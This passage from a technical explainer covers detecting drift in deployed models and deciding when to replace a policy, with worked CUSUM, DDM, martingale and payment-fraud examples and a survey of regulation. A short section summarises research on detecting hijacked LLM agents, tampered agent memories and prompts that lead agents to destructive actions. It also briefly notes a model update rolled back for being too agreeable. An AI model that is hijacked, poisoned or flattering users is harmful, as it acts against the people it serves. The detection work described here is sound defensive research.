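CUSUM raises an alarm at the eighth reading. No reading reaches 47, which is three standard deviations above normal, so a rule that checks each reading against that limit raises no alarm. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, CUSUM takes about 10 readings on average to detect this change, and the single-value rule takes about 44.

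### DDM

The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, monitors a model's mistakes, so it needs outcome feedback. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) gives its formulas. After i decisions, p_i is the share that were wrong, and its standard deviation is:

s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i)

DDM stores p_min and s_min, the values of p_i and s_i when their sum was lowest. It gives a warning when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2s_min and signals drift when the sum reaches p_min + 3s_min.

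For example, suppose a model makes 50 mistakes in its first 1,000 decisions, its best period. Then p_min is 5% and s_min is about 0.7%, so the warning level is 6.4% and the drift level is 7.1%. If the error rate for new decisions doubles to 10%, DDM gives a warning after about 160 more decisions and declares drift after about 390.

If the same change happens after 10,000 good decisions, DDM takes about 960 more to declare drift, because the new mistakes have to raise an average over many more decisions. A variant called RDDM discards old results to avoid this problem, as *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) explains. DDM also has trouble with slow drift. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes another variant, EDDM, which is meant to deal with slow drift by measuring the number of decisions between mistakes.

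### Tests that can be checked at any time

If an engineer checks an ordinary test every day and stops at the first alarm, the chance of a false alarm grows with each check. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of producing at least one. A martingale test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, so engineers can check it as often as they like.

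*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains such tests as a betting game. Each new case gets a score for how strange it is, such as the size of the model's error. The software then calculates p, the share of earlier cases that are stranger, breaking ties at random. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that new cases will be unusually strange. Each case multiplies the gambler's money by:

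h(p) = 1.5 − p

If nothing has changed, p averages 0.5 and the average multiplier is 1, so no betting strategy makes a profit on average. Suppose the next five values of p are 0.1, 0.3, 0.05, 0.6 and 0.2. The multipliers are then 1.4, 1.2, 1.45, 0.9 and 1.3, and the $1 becomes $2.85. If p were 0.1 in every case instead, the $1 would grow to more than $100 after 14 cases.

If nothing has changed, the chance of ever reaching c times the starting amount is at most 1/c, a result called Ville's inequality. If the starting amount is $1, an alarm set at $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely.

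This strict guarantee can delay detection, since a gambler who has lost money for months must win it back before reaching $100. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure avoids this by adding up the results of gamblers who started at different times, but it guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least c cases.

### False alarms and delay

For any of these detectors, a higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. The next table shows this for the robot's CUSUM, again assuming independent, normally distributed readings.

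| Threshold, h | Average readings before a false alarm | Average readings to detect the 2 cm change |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 340 | 8 |
| 10 | about 940 | 10 |
| 16 | about 19,000 | 16 |

Doubling the threshold from 8 to 16 doubles the delay but makes false alarms more than 50 times rarer. A higher threshold is therefore often better, unless the harm during the eight extra readings would be serious.

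A monitor that runs more tests also needs a lower false alarm rate per test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* made roughly 375,000 hourly comparisons across all the services it followed. A 1% false alarm rate would have produced about 3,700 false alarms. The researchers reported a change only when S was above a fixed minimum and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so they probably missed some small changes.

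Another option is to raise an alarm only when a change lasts. Ghassemi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G*, propose this for agents that control mobile networks. A two-sample test would have to keep finding a difference throughout a monitoring period before the alarm was raised. They leave the choice of test, threshold and period to a later study.

### Why an updating baseline can hide slow drift

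A detector also needs a baseline, a record of what is normal. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, recommends collecting two to four weeks of data and then updating the baseline regularly. It warns that a detector whose baseline is frozen at deployment will eventually mark every day as abnormal. The guide suggests weekly updates for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or less frequent updates for stable ones.

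Updating the baseline can hide the gradual changes that monitoring should find. Suppose the number of high-signal payments falls by one a day, from 500 to 455 over 45 days. If the company compares each day with the average of the previous seven, the difference is always four payments. Daily counts vary randomly by about 22, so this comparison will probably never raise an alarm. A comparison with the original 500 shows a fall of 45.

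*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* has a similar weakness, because it compares each day with the day before. If a provider moved requests to a new model gradually over several weeks, the daily differences might stay too small to report.

It makes sense to keep two baselines, a recent one to detect sudden changes and one from deployment to detect changes that accumulate. The deployment baseline is especially useful for a frozen policy, because developers tested that exact policy under the original conditions. Comparing against it will also trigger alarms about harmless changes, such as an increase in customers, which someone has to investigate before accepting them as normal.

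### Monitoring the payment agent

On a typical day, 5% of the payment agent's 10,000 payments carry a high signal. The standard error of this share, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is:

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000) ≈ 0.22 percentage points

The harmless change discussed earlier, in which high-signal payments double, raises the share from 5% to 10%. This is about 23 standard errors in one day's data, so almost any detector would find it immediately. The harmful change, in which 45 frauds start to look low-risk, lowers the share from 5% to 4.55%, a drop of about 2 standard errors. Chance alone produces a difference that large on about one day in 25.

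A CUSUM for decreases, with settings equivalent to the robot's, would detect the harmful change in about four days. But payments also vary by day of the week and season, which could easily hide a difference of 45. An employee who noticed the fall might even welcome it as a sign that fewer payments were suspicious.

The company can detect only part of the problem from outcomes. Customers eventually report fraud on payments that the agent allowed, so the company would learn that missed frauds had risen from 40 to 85 a day. But it would not learn that it could save 700 a day by no longer blocking high-signal payments, because it never finds out whether a blocked payment was fraud.

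The company's records would look almost the same if 45 new fraudsters had arrived with low signals while the original 60 high-signal frauds continued. The main difference would be 500 blocked payments a day instead of 455. In that case, the agent would be right to keep blocking.

To find out, the company can let through a few high-signal payments, chosen at random. At the old fraud rate of 12%, allowing one costs 0.12 × 100 = 12 on average, and blocking it costs 0.88 × 5 = 4.40. Letting through five a day therefore costs an extra 5 × 7.60 = 38 a day. Gathering 100 payments takes 20 days and costs an extra 760.

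The company then has to wait for customers to report any fraud. If it counts unreported payments as good too early, it will underestimate the fraud rate. For example, if customers have reported only half of the frauds, a true rate of 12% looks like 6%, and the company may wrongly conclude that fraud has fallen.

With complete outcomes, 100 payments are enough to distinguish the old fraud rate from the new one. The company would expect 12 frauds at the old rate of 12% and about three at the new rate of 3.3%. If it raises an alarm when it sees six or fewer frauds, it has a 95% chance of detecting the change and about a 4% chance of a false alarm.

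It is harder to show that the new rate is below the break-even point of 4.8%. The company would need about 600 outcomes for the difference to be two standard errors, which would take 120 days at five a day. If it let through 50 payments a day, it would have 600 outcomes in 12 days, but this would cost 380 a day at the old fraud rate.

Sampling five payments a day costs about 13,900 a year. The agent would waste that much in 20 days after the harmful change, so sampling saves money if the company would otherwise take several weeks longer to notice the problem. The same method may be unacceptable where a single wrong action could injure someone.

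### Detecting harm with few outcomes or none

Without outcome data, no detector can find a change that affects only the outcomes. If the inputs and the policy stay the same, so does all the data the detector receives. Any method meant to detect harm without outcome data therefore depends on an assumption about how the inputs relate to mistakes.

One approach is to train a second model to predict when the first will be wrong. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 method of this kind by Amoukou and colleagues that raises an alarm when predicted errors rise. A shift toward easy cases need not trigger the alarm, but the second model may also become outdated.

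Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, correct such predictions with a small number of true outcomes. In its simplest form, their estimate is:

estimated error = predicted error on unchecked cases + (true error − predicted error) on checked cases

Suppose a second model estimates a 4% error rate on 1,000 unchecked cases. On 50 checked cases, it estimates 6%, but the true rate is 10%. The corrected estimate is 4 + (10 − 6) = 8%. The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor, though a poor model makes the estimate less precise.

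Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one true outcome and 15 unchecked cases at each step. The table compares it with a method that uses only the true outcomes.

| Task | Average error passes the limit | Alarm with both kinds of data | Alarm with true outcomes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing images | step 600 | about step 760 | about step 800 |
| A language model answering questions | step 280 | about step 500 | about step 530 |

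On the image task, a method that used no true outcomes never raised an alarm during the experiment. The combined method reduced the delay by 20% on the images and 12% on the questions, which is useful but modest. With that method, the language model's alarm still came 220 steps after its average error passed the limit. By default, the tests allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Lowering that chance would have made the delays longer.

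Detection can be much faster if outcomes arrive promptly. *WATCH* runs two martingale tests, one on the inputs alone and one on the model's errors after adjusting for the new mix of inputs. If only the input test raises an alarm, the shift is probably harmless. If only the error test does, concept drift is likely. If both do, the inputs have probably moved too far from the training data for the adjustment to work.

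On medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues detected concept drift after an average of 116 cases, compared with 537 for a method that tracked the error rate directly. Both methods had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The experiment revealed each outcome immediately after the prediction, but a fraud team or a bank waiting to see whether borrowers default cannot expect outcomes that quickly.

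### Unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning

An agent acting in the physical world can get useful evidence at every step by comparing what happened with what normally follows its action. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sensory anomalies, such as noise in the observations, from semantic ones, such as a change in gravity. In the notation used earlier, sensory anomalies are changes in O and semantic anomalies are changes in T.

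In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared 15 detectors on frozen policies in six simulated environments, including a lunar lander and a walking humanoid. The main comparison used four faults: noisy sensors, missing readings, a sudden shift in the readings and a sticking actuator. The researchers set each detector to raise an alarm on about 5% of normal steps.

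| Detector | Average delay in steps | False alarms when set to catch 95% of faulty steps |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' new detector (ACTI) | 11.1 | 12.8% |
| Group of models that predict the next state (PEDM) | 12.5 | 22.0% |
| Distance from normal states | 53.1 | 38.5% |
| CUSUM on each state variable | 182.5 | 50.5% |

The fastest detectors all learn what normally follows each action. The CUSUM in this test looked for lasting shifts in the state variables, which vary widely as a robot moves. It might do better on a model's prediction errors, which should stay near their normal level until something changes.

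The short delays look less impressive given the false alarm rate. A detector that fired at random on 5% of steps would also raise an alarm within about 20 steps on average. In practice, false alarms tend to come in groups, so they interrupt the robot less often than random ones would, but a warehouse would still need a much lower rate.

Averaging scores over several steps helps with this but adds some delay. For faults of medium severity, a 20-step average raised ACTI's AUC from 0.929 to 0.969 and increased the delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2. Here the AUC is the probability that a faulty step scores higher than the same moment in a matching run without a fault.

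This matching matters because scores often rise during a normal run. When Mittag and colleagues instead compared the later part of each run with the earlier part, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find faults in runs that had none. Some published detection rates may be too high for this reason.

Delayed observations were difficult to detect. ACTI's AUC for them was only about 0.68 in two of the environments, because a reading from a few steps ago still looks plausible. None of the 15 detectors used rewards, so they could not detect a change in the reward. If a warehouse starts to require more space between robots and shelves, such a detector will not flag the change.

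### Behavioral baselines for language-model agents

Developers can monitor what an agent built on a language model does as well as what it receives. AWS suggests tracking how many rounds of reasoning the agent uses, which tools it selects, how often it passes a case to a person and how many tasks it completes. A sudden rise in handovers could mean that customers have started asking harder questions or that someone has edited the instructions. Rerunning the fixed tests can help distinguish the two.

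Similar measures can help detect a hijacked agent. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors that use ten features of a run, including its length, the variety of tools and the share of actions that write data. These features do not depend on tool names, so developers can calculate them even for tools that are new to the detector.

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose attackers hijack one run in 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of hijacked runs but also flags 5% of normal ones. In 100,000 runs, it catches 95 of the 100 hijacked runs and raises 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

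*DriftGuard* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in finding stored memories that an attacker has tampered with and that change an agent's behavior. In one test, only about 4% of the memories were harmful, so a random ranking would have an average precision of about 4%, where precision is the share of flagged memories that are harmful. The best existing method, Claude Opus 5 given a few examples, reached 13%. A detector trained for the task did better, but it needed examples showing how each memory had altered the agent's behavior.

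*Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a detector for changes in an agent's usual character. The detector raised an alert on 19 of 20 prompts designed to make agents misbehave, such as by taking a destructive action without checking first. These prompts were written by hand, so real deviations may be harder to detect. Showing the alerts to six language models made their behavior modestly safer, though the improvement depended on the type of behavior.

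## When and how to replace a deployed policy

An alarm can signal that something has changed, but not whether replacing the policy is worthwhile. Replacing it costs money for data, training, testing and sometimes official approval, and the new policy may make mistakes that the old one avoided. Developers can replace a policy on fixed dates, after an alarm, or when they expect to lose more by waiting than the replacement would cost.

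### The best interval for steady drift

Suppose a company's daily loss from keeping an old policy starts at zero after each replacement and grows by c every day. This loss is regret, which counts only the costs that a new policy could recover. For example, when 45 payment frauds started to look low-risk, daily costs rose by 4,500, but a new policy could recover only 700 of that.

If the company replaces the policy every T days, the daily loss climbs from 0 to cT and averages cT/2. A replacement that costs K adds K/T a day:

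average daily cost = K/T + cT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where K/T² = c/2, which gives:

T = √(2K/c)

With K = 8,000 and c = 10, the best interval is √1,600 = 40 days.

| Interval | Replacement cost per day | Average daily loss | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| 30 days | 267 | 150 | 417 |
| 40 days | 200 | 200 | 400 |
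| 60 days | 133 | 300 | 433 |
| 80 days | 100 | 400 | 500 |

The exact interval matters little, since halving or doubling it raises the total by only 25%. A rough estimate of c is also good enough. If the company's estimate is a quarter of the true value, its interval will be twice as long as it should be, and its costs will be 25% above the minimum.

Slow outcome feedback adds a loss that changing the replacement interval can't remove. If customers take 30 days to report fraud, the newest complete data are already 30 days old when training begins, so the daily loss starts at 300 instead of zero. The best interval is still 40 days, and the company would need faster reports to avoid the extra 300.

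### Sudden and temporary changes

The formula fails when the loss jumps instead of growing steadily. Suppose nothing changes for a year and then the daily loss rises from zero to 700. Until the jump, every scheduled replacement wastes 8,000. If the jump comes at a random point in a 40-day cycle, the company waits 20 days on average for the next replacement and loses 14,000. With an alarm that goes off after four days and a new policy ready to install, it would lose 2,800. The scheduled replacement may not help if its training data comes from before the jump.

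A false alarm could trigger an unnecessary replacement. So could an alarm set off by a real change, such as the doubling of high-signal payments, because the existing rule may still be the best available.

The third approach compares costs directly. At 700 a day, a replacement that costs 8,000 pays for itself in just under 12 days, so the company should replace the policy if it expects the change to last longer than that. A two-week holiday season would barely justify a new policy, especially since the company might need the old one again afterwards.

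If nobody knows how long the change will last, the company can wait until its accumulated regret reaches K and then replace the policy. If the change ends sooner, the company avoids an unnecessary replacement. If the change continues, the company pays 8,000 in losses and 8,000 for the replacement, twice what it would have paid by replacing the policy on the first day. Its total cost is never more than twice that of the best decision in hindsight. With steady drift, the same rule gives the 40-day interval, because the accumulated loss after 40 days is 10 × 40²/2 = 8,000.

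Regret is hard to measure. The payment company can estimate it only by letting some suspicious payments through, so it may have to rely on a schedule and alarms until it has enough samples.

### Recalibrating instead of retraining

A developer can sometimes repair a model without retraining it. If the model still ranks cases well but its probabilities are too high or too low, recalibration adjusts the probabilities and keeps the ranking. In a study of 1.35 million loans, Rahman and Tabassum tested a rule for choosing each year whether to do nothing, recalibrate, retrain or do both. They rated the effort of these options at 0, 1, 5 and 6, because training and approving a new model takes more work than recalibrating one.

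The model predicted defaults from ten characteristics, such as income, credit score and the size of the loan, and faced nine yearly tests, from 2010 to 2018. The rule measured drift by comparing each year's loans with those of recent years:

- With little drift, it did nothing.
- With moderate drift, it recalibrated the model if the probabilities had become too inaccurate.
- With severe drift, it retrained the model, and also recalibrated it if the probabilities or the ranking had become too inaccurate.

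In the results below, calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates. Volatility is the average yearly change in AUC plus the average yearly change in calibration error.

| Approach | Average AUC | Calibration error | Volatility | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
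| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Let the rule choose | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The rule retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice in nine years. It achieved about 60% of the improvement in AUC from retraining every year, at a reported 73% lower cost. The reported total is 12, but one retraining and two recalibrations cost 7 at the study's own prices. The difference equals the price of one training run, so the total may include the initial training, which the study did not charge to the model without updates.

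Yearly recalibration made the average probabilities more accurate but less steady. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that each correction partly fit random variation in a single year's loans. Even a correction that takes little work can therefore cause problems if a developer applies it automatically.

The evidence for the rule itself is weaker. Its drift thresholds were set using the same nine years of data used to test it, so a lender in 2010 could not have known them. Its advantage in volatility over yearly retraining may also be due to chance, since the 95% ranges overlap (0.026–0.069 for the rule and 0.028–0.066 for retraining). The study also assumed that each year's defaults were known before the next year's decisions, but a loan can take several years to default.

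Low volatility is also a questionable goal, because a model that performs equally badly every year has zero volatility. A version of the rule with only one recalibration had the same AUC and a lower calibration error, 0.026, but its volatility was 0.035. A lender that sets interest rates from the predicted probabilities might well prefer that version.

Ghassemi and colleagues propose a longer series of repairs for agents that control mobile networks. The software first recalibrates how it scales the agent's inputs, then fine-tunes the agent on recent data. If a set number of attempts fail, it switches to another available agent, or to a rule-based safety policy if no other agent is suitable. In a test with emulated agents on one workstation, artificial drift triggered recalibration, fine-tuning and then a switch. Fine-tuning took about 21 minutes on a graphics processor. The system has not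 yet controlled a live network.

### Why a better policy can still break things

Suppose the old policy is right 90% of the time and the new one 92%. If their errors are independent, the old policy is right and the new one wrong in 0.90 × 0.08 = 7.2% of cases:

| | New policy right | New policy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy right | 82.8% | 7.2% |
| Old policy wrong | 9.2% | 0.8% |

In 10,000 decisions, the replacement corrects 920 mistakes and introduces 720. The average improves by only 200, yet 1,640 cases have a different result.

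The same cases are often hard for different real policies, so their errors overlap more than this. If both policies are wrong on the same 5% of cases, the new policy introduces errors in 3% of cases and corrects them in 5%. The share of cases with new errors can be anywhere from 0 to 8%, and the two accuracy figures alone do not determine it.

New errors can do more harm than the same number of old ones because people have adapted to the old policy. Suppose the payment agent often blocks genuine purchases from one airline, and the company's staff have learned to check those by hand. If the new version handles the airline correctly but blocks genuine purchases from a hotel chain instead, the staff will check the wrong payments until someone notices. The new errors may also mostly affect one group of customers. If the agent has external memory, a new model can lose facts that the old one preserved,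 as happened in AgingBench.

To find such cases, a developer can run both versions on the same examples and read the ones where only the new version is wrong. Using the same examples also makes the improvement easier to measure. If the two versions' errors are independent, a two-point gain is twice its standard error at about 1,640 examples. If both versions are wrong on the same 5% of the examples, about 800 are enough, because the versions disagree less often and the measured gain varies less by chance.

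### Shadow running

In a shadow run, the new policy receives the same live inputs as the old one. The software records the new policy's choices but carries out only the old policy's actions. The developer can count disagreements and find crashes or delays without risk to customers.

A shadow run is an incomplete test when a policy's actions affect what happens next. If a new warehouse policy would brake later than the old one, the records show the disagreement but not whether the robot would have stopped in time. The new policy also never has to recover from its own mistakes. Training on an expert's demonstrations has the same weakness.

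The company eventually learns from customers' reports whether the payment agent's old policy was right to allow a payment that the new one would block, but it never finds out whether the old policy was right to block a payment that the new one would allow.

A simulator can fill some of these gaps. Ghassemi and colleagues propose testing each new configuration in a simulated copy of the network and deploying the configuration only if the simulation shows an improvement. Checking one command took 85 milliseconds in their tests. They update the simulation with real results, but it can still miss effects it does not model.

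### Release to a small share of traffic

After a shadow run, the company can let the new policy make a small share of the real decisions. If it handles 1% of the 10,000 daily payments, a serious fault affects at most 100 payments a day.

The small share also makes rare faults slow to appear. If n independent decisions contain no faults, the true fault rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that faults affect fewer than one decision in 1,000, the company needs 3,000 decisions without a fault. Collecting them takes 30 days at 1% of traffic and three days at 10%. The usual compromise is to start with a very small share, which would reveal common faults, and then increase it in steps.

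Dividing traffic between the old and new policies by customer often makes sense, so that nobody gets one policy in the morning and the other in the afternoon. A driverless car company might try the new policy in one district or on a few vehicles.

Some problems appear only at full scale. Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in smaller power cuts, but they overloaded the support team when a large outage affected a large fleet. Fraudsters have little reason to study a policy that handles 1% of payments. A successful small release is therefore weak evidence about how a policy will cope with congestion, copies of the policy failing together, or opponents who adapt.

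### Rollback and fallback

Rollback means reinstalling the previous version. OpenAI did this in 2025 when it reversed the update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable. Rollback is quickest if the developer has kept everything the old version needs, including its parameters, instructions, tools and a copy of its memory. The developer should decide in advance which results will trigger a rollback, since a team that has spent months on a new version may be reluctant to withdraw it.

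Reinstalling the old policy does not undo what the new one did, such as sending a payment. If the new version rewrote the agent's notes, the old version may misread them. Drift may also have made the old policy unreliable before it was replaced.

A fallback rule covers cases where neither version is safe to use. It should be simple enough to test thoroughly, even if it performs worse. For the payment company, allowing everything would cost 10,000 a day instead of the usual 6,200, but it would keep the service running for a few hours while engineers found the fault. Robots often stop as a fallback, but this isn't always safe, as when the Waymo cars stopped in intersections.

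### Certifying how far an update changes behavior

Ariq and Shahid (2026), in *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, describe a check that limits how much an update can change a policy. They call it Certified Anchor-Based Adaptation, or CABA. It works with any training method that produces a comparable policy:

1. Before training, the developer sets aside some past observations, called anchors.
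2. Training on the other data produces a candidate policy.
3. The software creates blends of the old and new parameters, θ = (1 − α) × θ_old + α × θ_new, with α between 0 and 1.
4. For each blend, it measures how far the action probabilities have moved at every anchor.
5. It installs the blend with the largest α for which no anchor exceeds a limit, ε. If every blend fails, the old policy stays in place.

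The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities:

D = Σ_a π_old(a | z) × ln(π_old(a | z) / π_new(a | z))

Here z is what the policy receives at an anchor. Suppose the old policy blocks a payment with probability 90%, and ε is 0.05. If the new policy blocks it with probability 80%, D is 0.037 and the payment passes the check. At 75%, D is 0.072 and the payment fails. The calculation only compares the two policies, so the developer does not need to know the right action. CABA uses the largest divergence instead of the average because an average could hide a drastic change in one important situation.

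The check alone covers only the anchors. To extend it, Ariq and Shahid assume that every protected situation lies within a distance ρ of some anchor, and that the divergence changes by at most L per unit of distance. It then follows that:

D ≤ ε + Lρ

for all protected situations. If L = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, for instance, the limit rises from 0.05 to 0.15. Random anchors can easily miss rare dangers, so a developer would have to add those deliberately.

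Ariq and Shahid also derive a limit on the loss of reward. If κ is the largest possible divergence in any situation the old policy can reach, a task has H steps, and each step earns between 0 and 1, the average reward per step changes by at most √(Hκ/2). With κ = 0.05, the limit is 0.5 for a ten-step task and 1 for a 40-step task. A limit of 1 covers the whole range of possible rewards, so it is no longer useful. The limits also add up over successive updates. A developer who compares each version only with the one before could accept a long series of small changes that together alter the policy completely.

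In the experiment, a linear model learned to recognize six activities, such as walking and sitting, from smartphone motion data. It learned from five groups of people in turn. Forgetting is the average drop from the model's best accuracy on each group.

| Method | Final accuracy across all groups | Forgetting (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updates | 93.0% | 1.01 |
| Updates that also train on old examples | 93.2% | 0.85 |
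| CABA, ε = 0.05 | 88.5% | 0.00 |
| No updates after the first group | 84.4% | 0.00 |

CABA prevented the measured forgetting, but the final model was 4.6 points less accurate than with ordinary updates. The final accuracy includes the earlier groups, so ordinary updates gave a better overall result despite some forgetting. The study tested the check on the anchors but not the wider guarantee, because it did not estimate ρ or L. It also did not test a language model or a robot.

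A more basic limitation is that CABA restricts good changes as well as bad ones. If a company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, the support agent's answer has to change, but an anchor that contains a refund question could block the correction. Ariq and Shahid recognize this danger and recommend explicit exceptions that a person must authorize, as well as a separate test of whether the update does its new job well. After concept drift, finding the right exceptions may take most of the effort.

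An agent's action can also change completely when the divergence is small. If the probabilities of two actions move from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, D is only 0.0008, but an agent that always takes the more probable action would switch to the other one. The certificate applies to the probabilities, so the developer has to test such an agent's choices separately.

### Aviation

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency set out its expectations for machine learning in the second issue of its concept paper on the subject. The guidance covers models that are trained and then "frozen" before approval. It excludes online learning, reinforcement learning, and systems that act without close human oversight. It is meant to help companies prepare for approval and is not binding.

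EASA took a step toward binding rules on November 10, 2025, when it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment. The agency says the notice responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that learning during operation "is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Developers would train the model offline and introduce new versions through controlled, documented changes, and operators would monitor its performance in service.

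EASA's ban on learning in operation was still a proposal in September 2026. Public comments had closed in March, but *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper that extends it to reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. Covering reinforcement learning does not in itself allow a system to learn in flight. Loon's balloon controller was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator and flew with a frozen policy, and an aircraft system could do the same.

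In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) also suggested asking applicants how they will detect and manage data drift and declining performance after deployment.

### Medical devices

In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. This definition is stricter than having fixed parameters. A frozen policy that chooses partly at random is not locked, because the same input can produce different actions.

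A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to an authorized device. Since December 2022, US law has also allowed the manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan should include the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

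For example, a plan might let a company retrain a scan-reading model on images from new hospitals, as long as each version passes a specified accuracy test. A plan can also include changes that the software makes automatically, so US rules allow a device to do some learning in use, but only within limits the FDA has reviewed in advance.

On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in everyday use. Its questions covered how to detect drift, what should trigger a response and what the response should be. The request created no new obligations, and the comment period ended on December 1, 2025.

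### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers both fixed and changing systems. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and the word "may" means a frozen policy can qualify. The Act's introductory text describes adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use.

The strictest relevant duties apply to high-risk systems. These include models that assess people's creditworthiness, but the Act makes an exception for software that detects financial fraud. A bank's lending model could therefore be high-risk, while an agent that only screens payments for fraud would not be.

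High-risk systems may keep learning after release, but Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires their developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop. A lending model could create one if it denied loans to a group and then learned from records with few repaid loans to that group.

A substantial modification can require a new assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider specified in advance and included in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The FDA's predetermined plans similarly let a developer obtain approval for a defined range of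 future versions.

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze performance data throughout the system's life. Freezing the parameters doesn't remove this duty.

The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its obligations apply in stages. The original text set August 2, 2026, as the start date for most high-risk systems, including credit scoring, and August 2, 2027, for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. Providers should check the Act's current text before relying on either set of dates. The Act's requirements reach aircraft systems separately, through aviation law and the rules that EASA is preparing.

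## Should a deployed policy keep learning?

US rules for medical devices and the EU AI Act both allow for systems that learn in use, so many developers have to decide whether theirs should. Behdin and colleagues argue that they usually should. Others argue that an agent should act only with a policy that someone has tested. The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because supporters of freezing generally accept replacing the policy regularly, and Behdin and colleagues accept that some agents never need to learn.

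### The argument for learning

Behdin and colleagues rely on three premises:

1. The agent cannot reach an optimal policy. Either no setting of its parameters gives one, or finding it would take more time, data or computing power than the developer has.
2. The world keeps changing after deployment, for the four reasons described earlier.
3. The agent still receives outcome feedback that it can trust, such as completed rides or accepted suggestions.

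They conclude that the best agent never stops learning. If every policy available to an agent is imperfect and feedback shows where the current one falls short, an agent that ignores the feedback earns less reward than it could.

Their exception is the solved game of checkers, where a program that plays the solution has nothing left to learn.

The argument may not need the second premise. Behdin and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Sutton and others in which an agent that kept adjusting its policy did better than one that settled on a policy, although the rules of the environment never changed. The agent could observe only part of the environment's state.

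The argument is weakest where it moves from the best possible agent to a real one. A particular learning algorithm may not beat a particular frozen policy, since it may forget old skills or follow misleading feedback. The loss from freezing may also be too small to matter. The first premise also depends on which policies we count, because a frozen policy with memory can adapt to some changes, as OpenAI's robot hand did. Behdin and colleagues, however, consider it an open question how far a language model can learn from its context alone.

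### Evidence from Cursor Tab and Lyft

Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how it learns from whether users accept its suggestions. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

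0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when users are more than 25% likely to accept it. The training method needs data from the current policy, so Cursor releases a version, collects users' responses and trains the next one. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The main benefit was that users saw fewer unwanted suggestions.

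This is good evidence that live feedback can improve a model, but it doesn't show that the model has to keep learning, because a copy frozen on release day might have kept the same advantage for months. To find out, Cursor would have to compare such a copy with the updated version several weeks later.

Acceptance is also an imperfect measure. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that optimizing for acceptance could favor many short, simple suggestions. That criticism applies only partly to Cursor, because its full reward accounts for a suggestion's size and its new model made fewer suggestions.

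Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe a system at Lyft that updates its estimates in real time. It estimates V(s), the future earnings of an available driver at a given place and time, and adjusts the estimate after each match:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × (r + γ^d × V(s′) − V(s))

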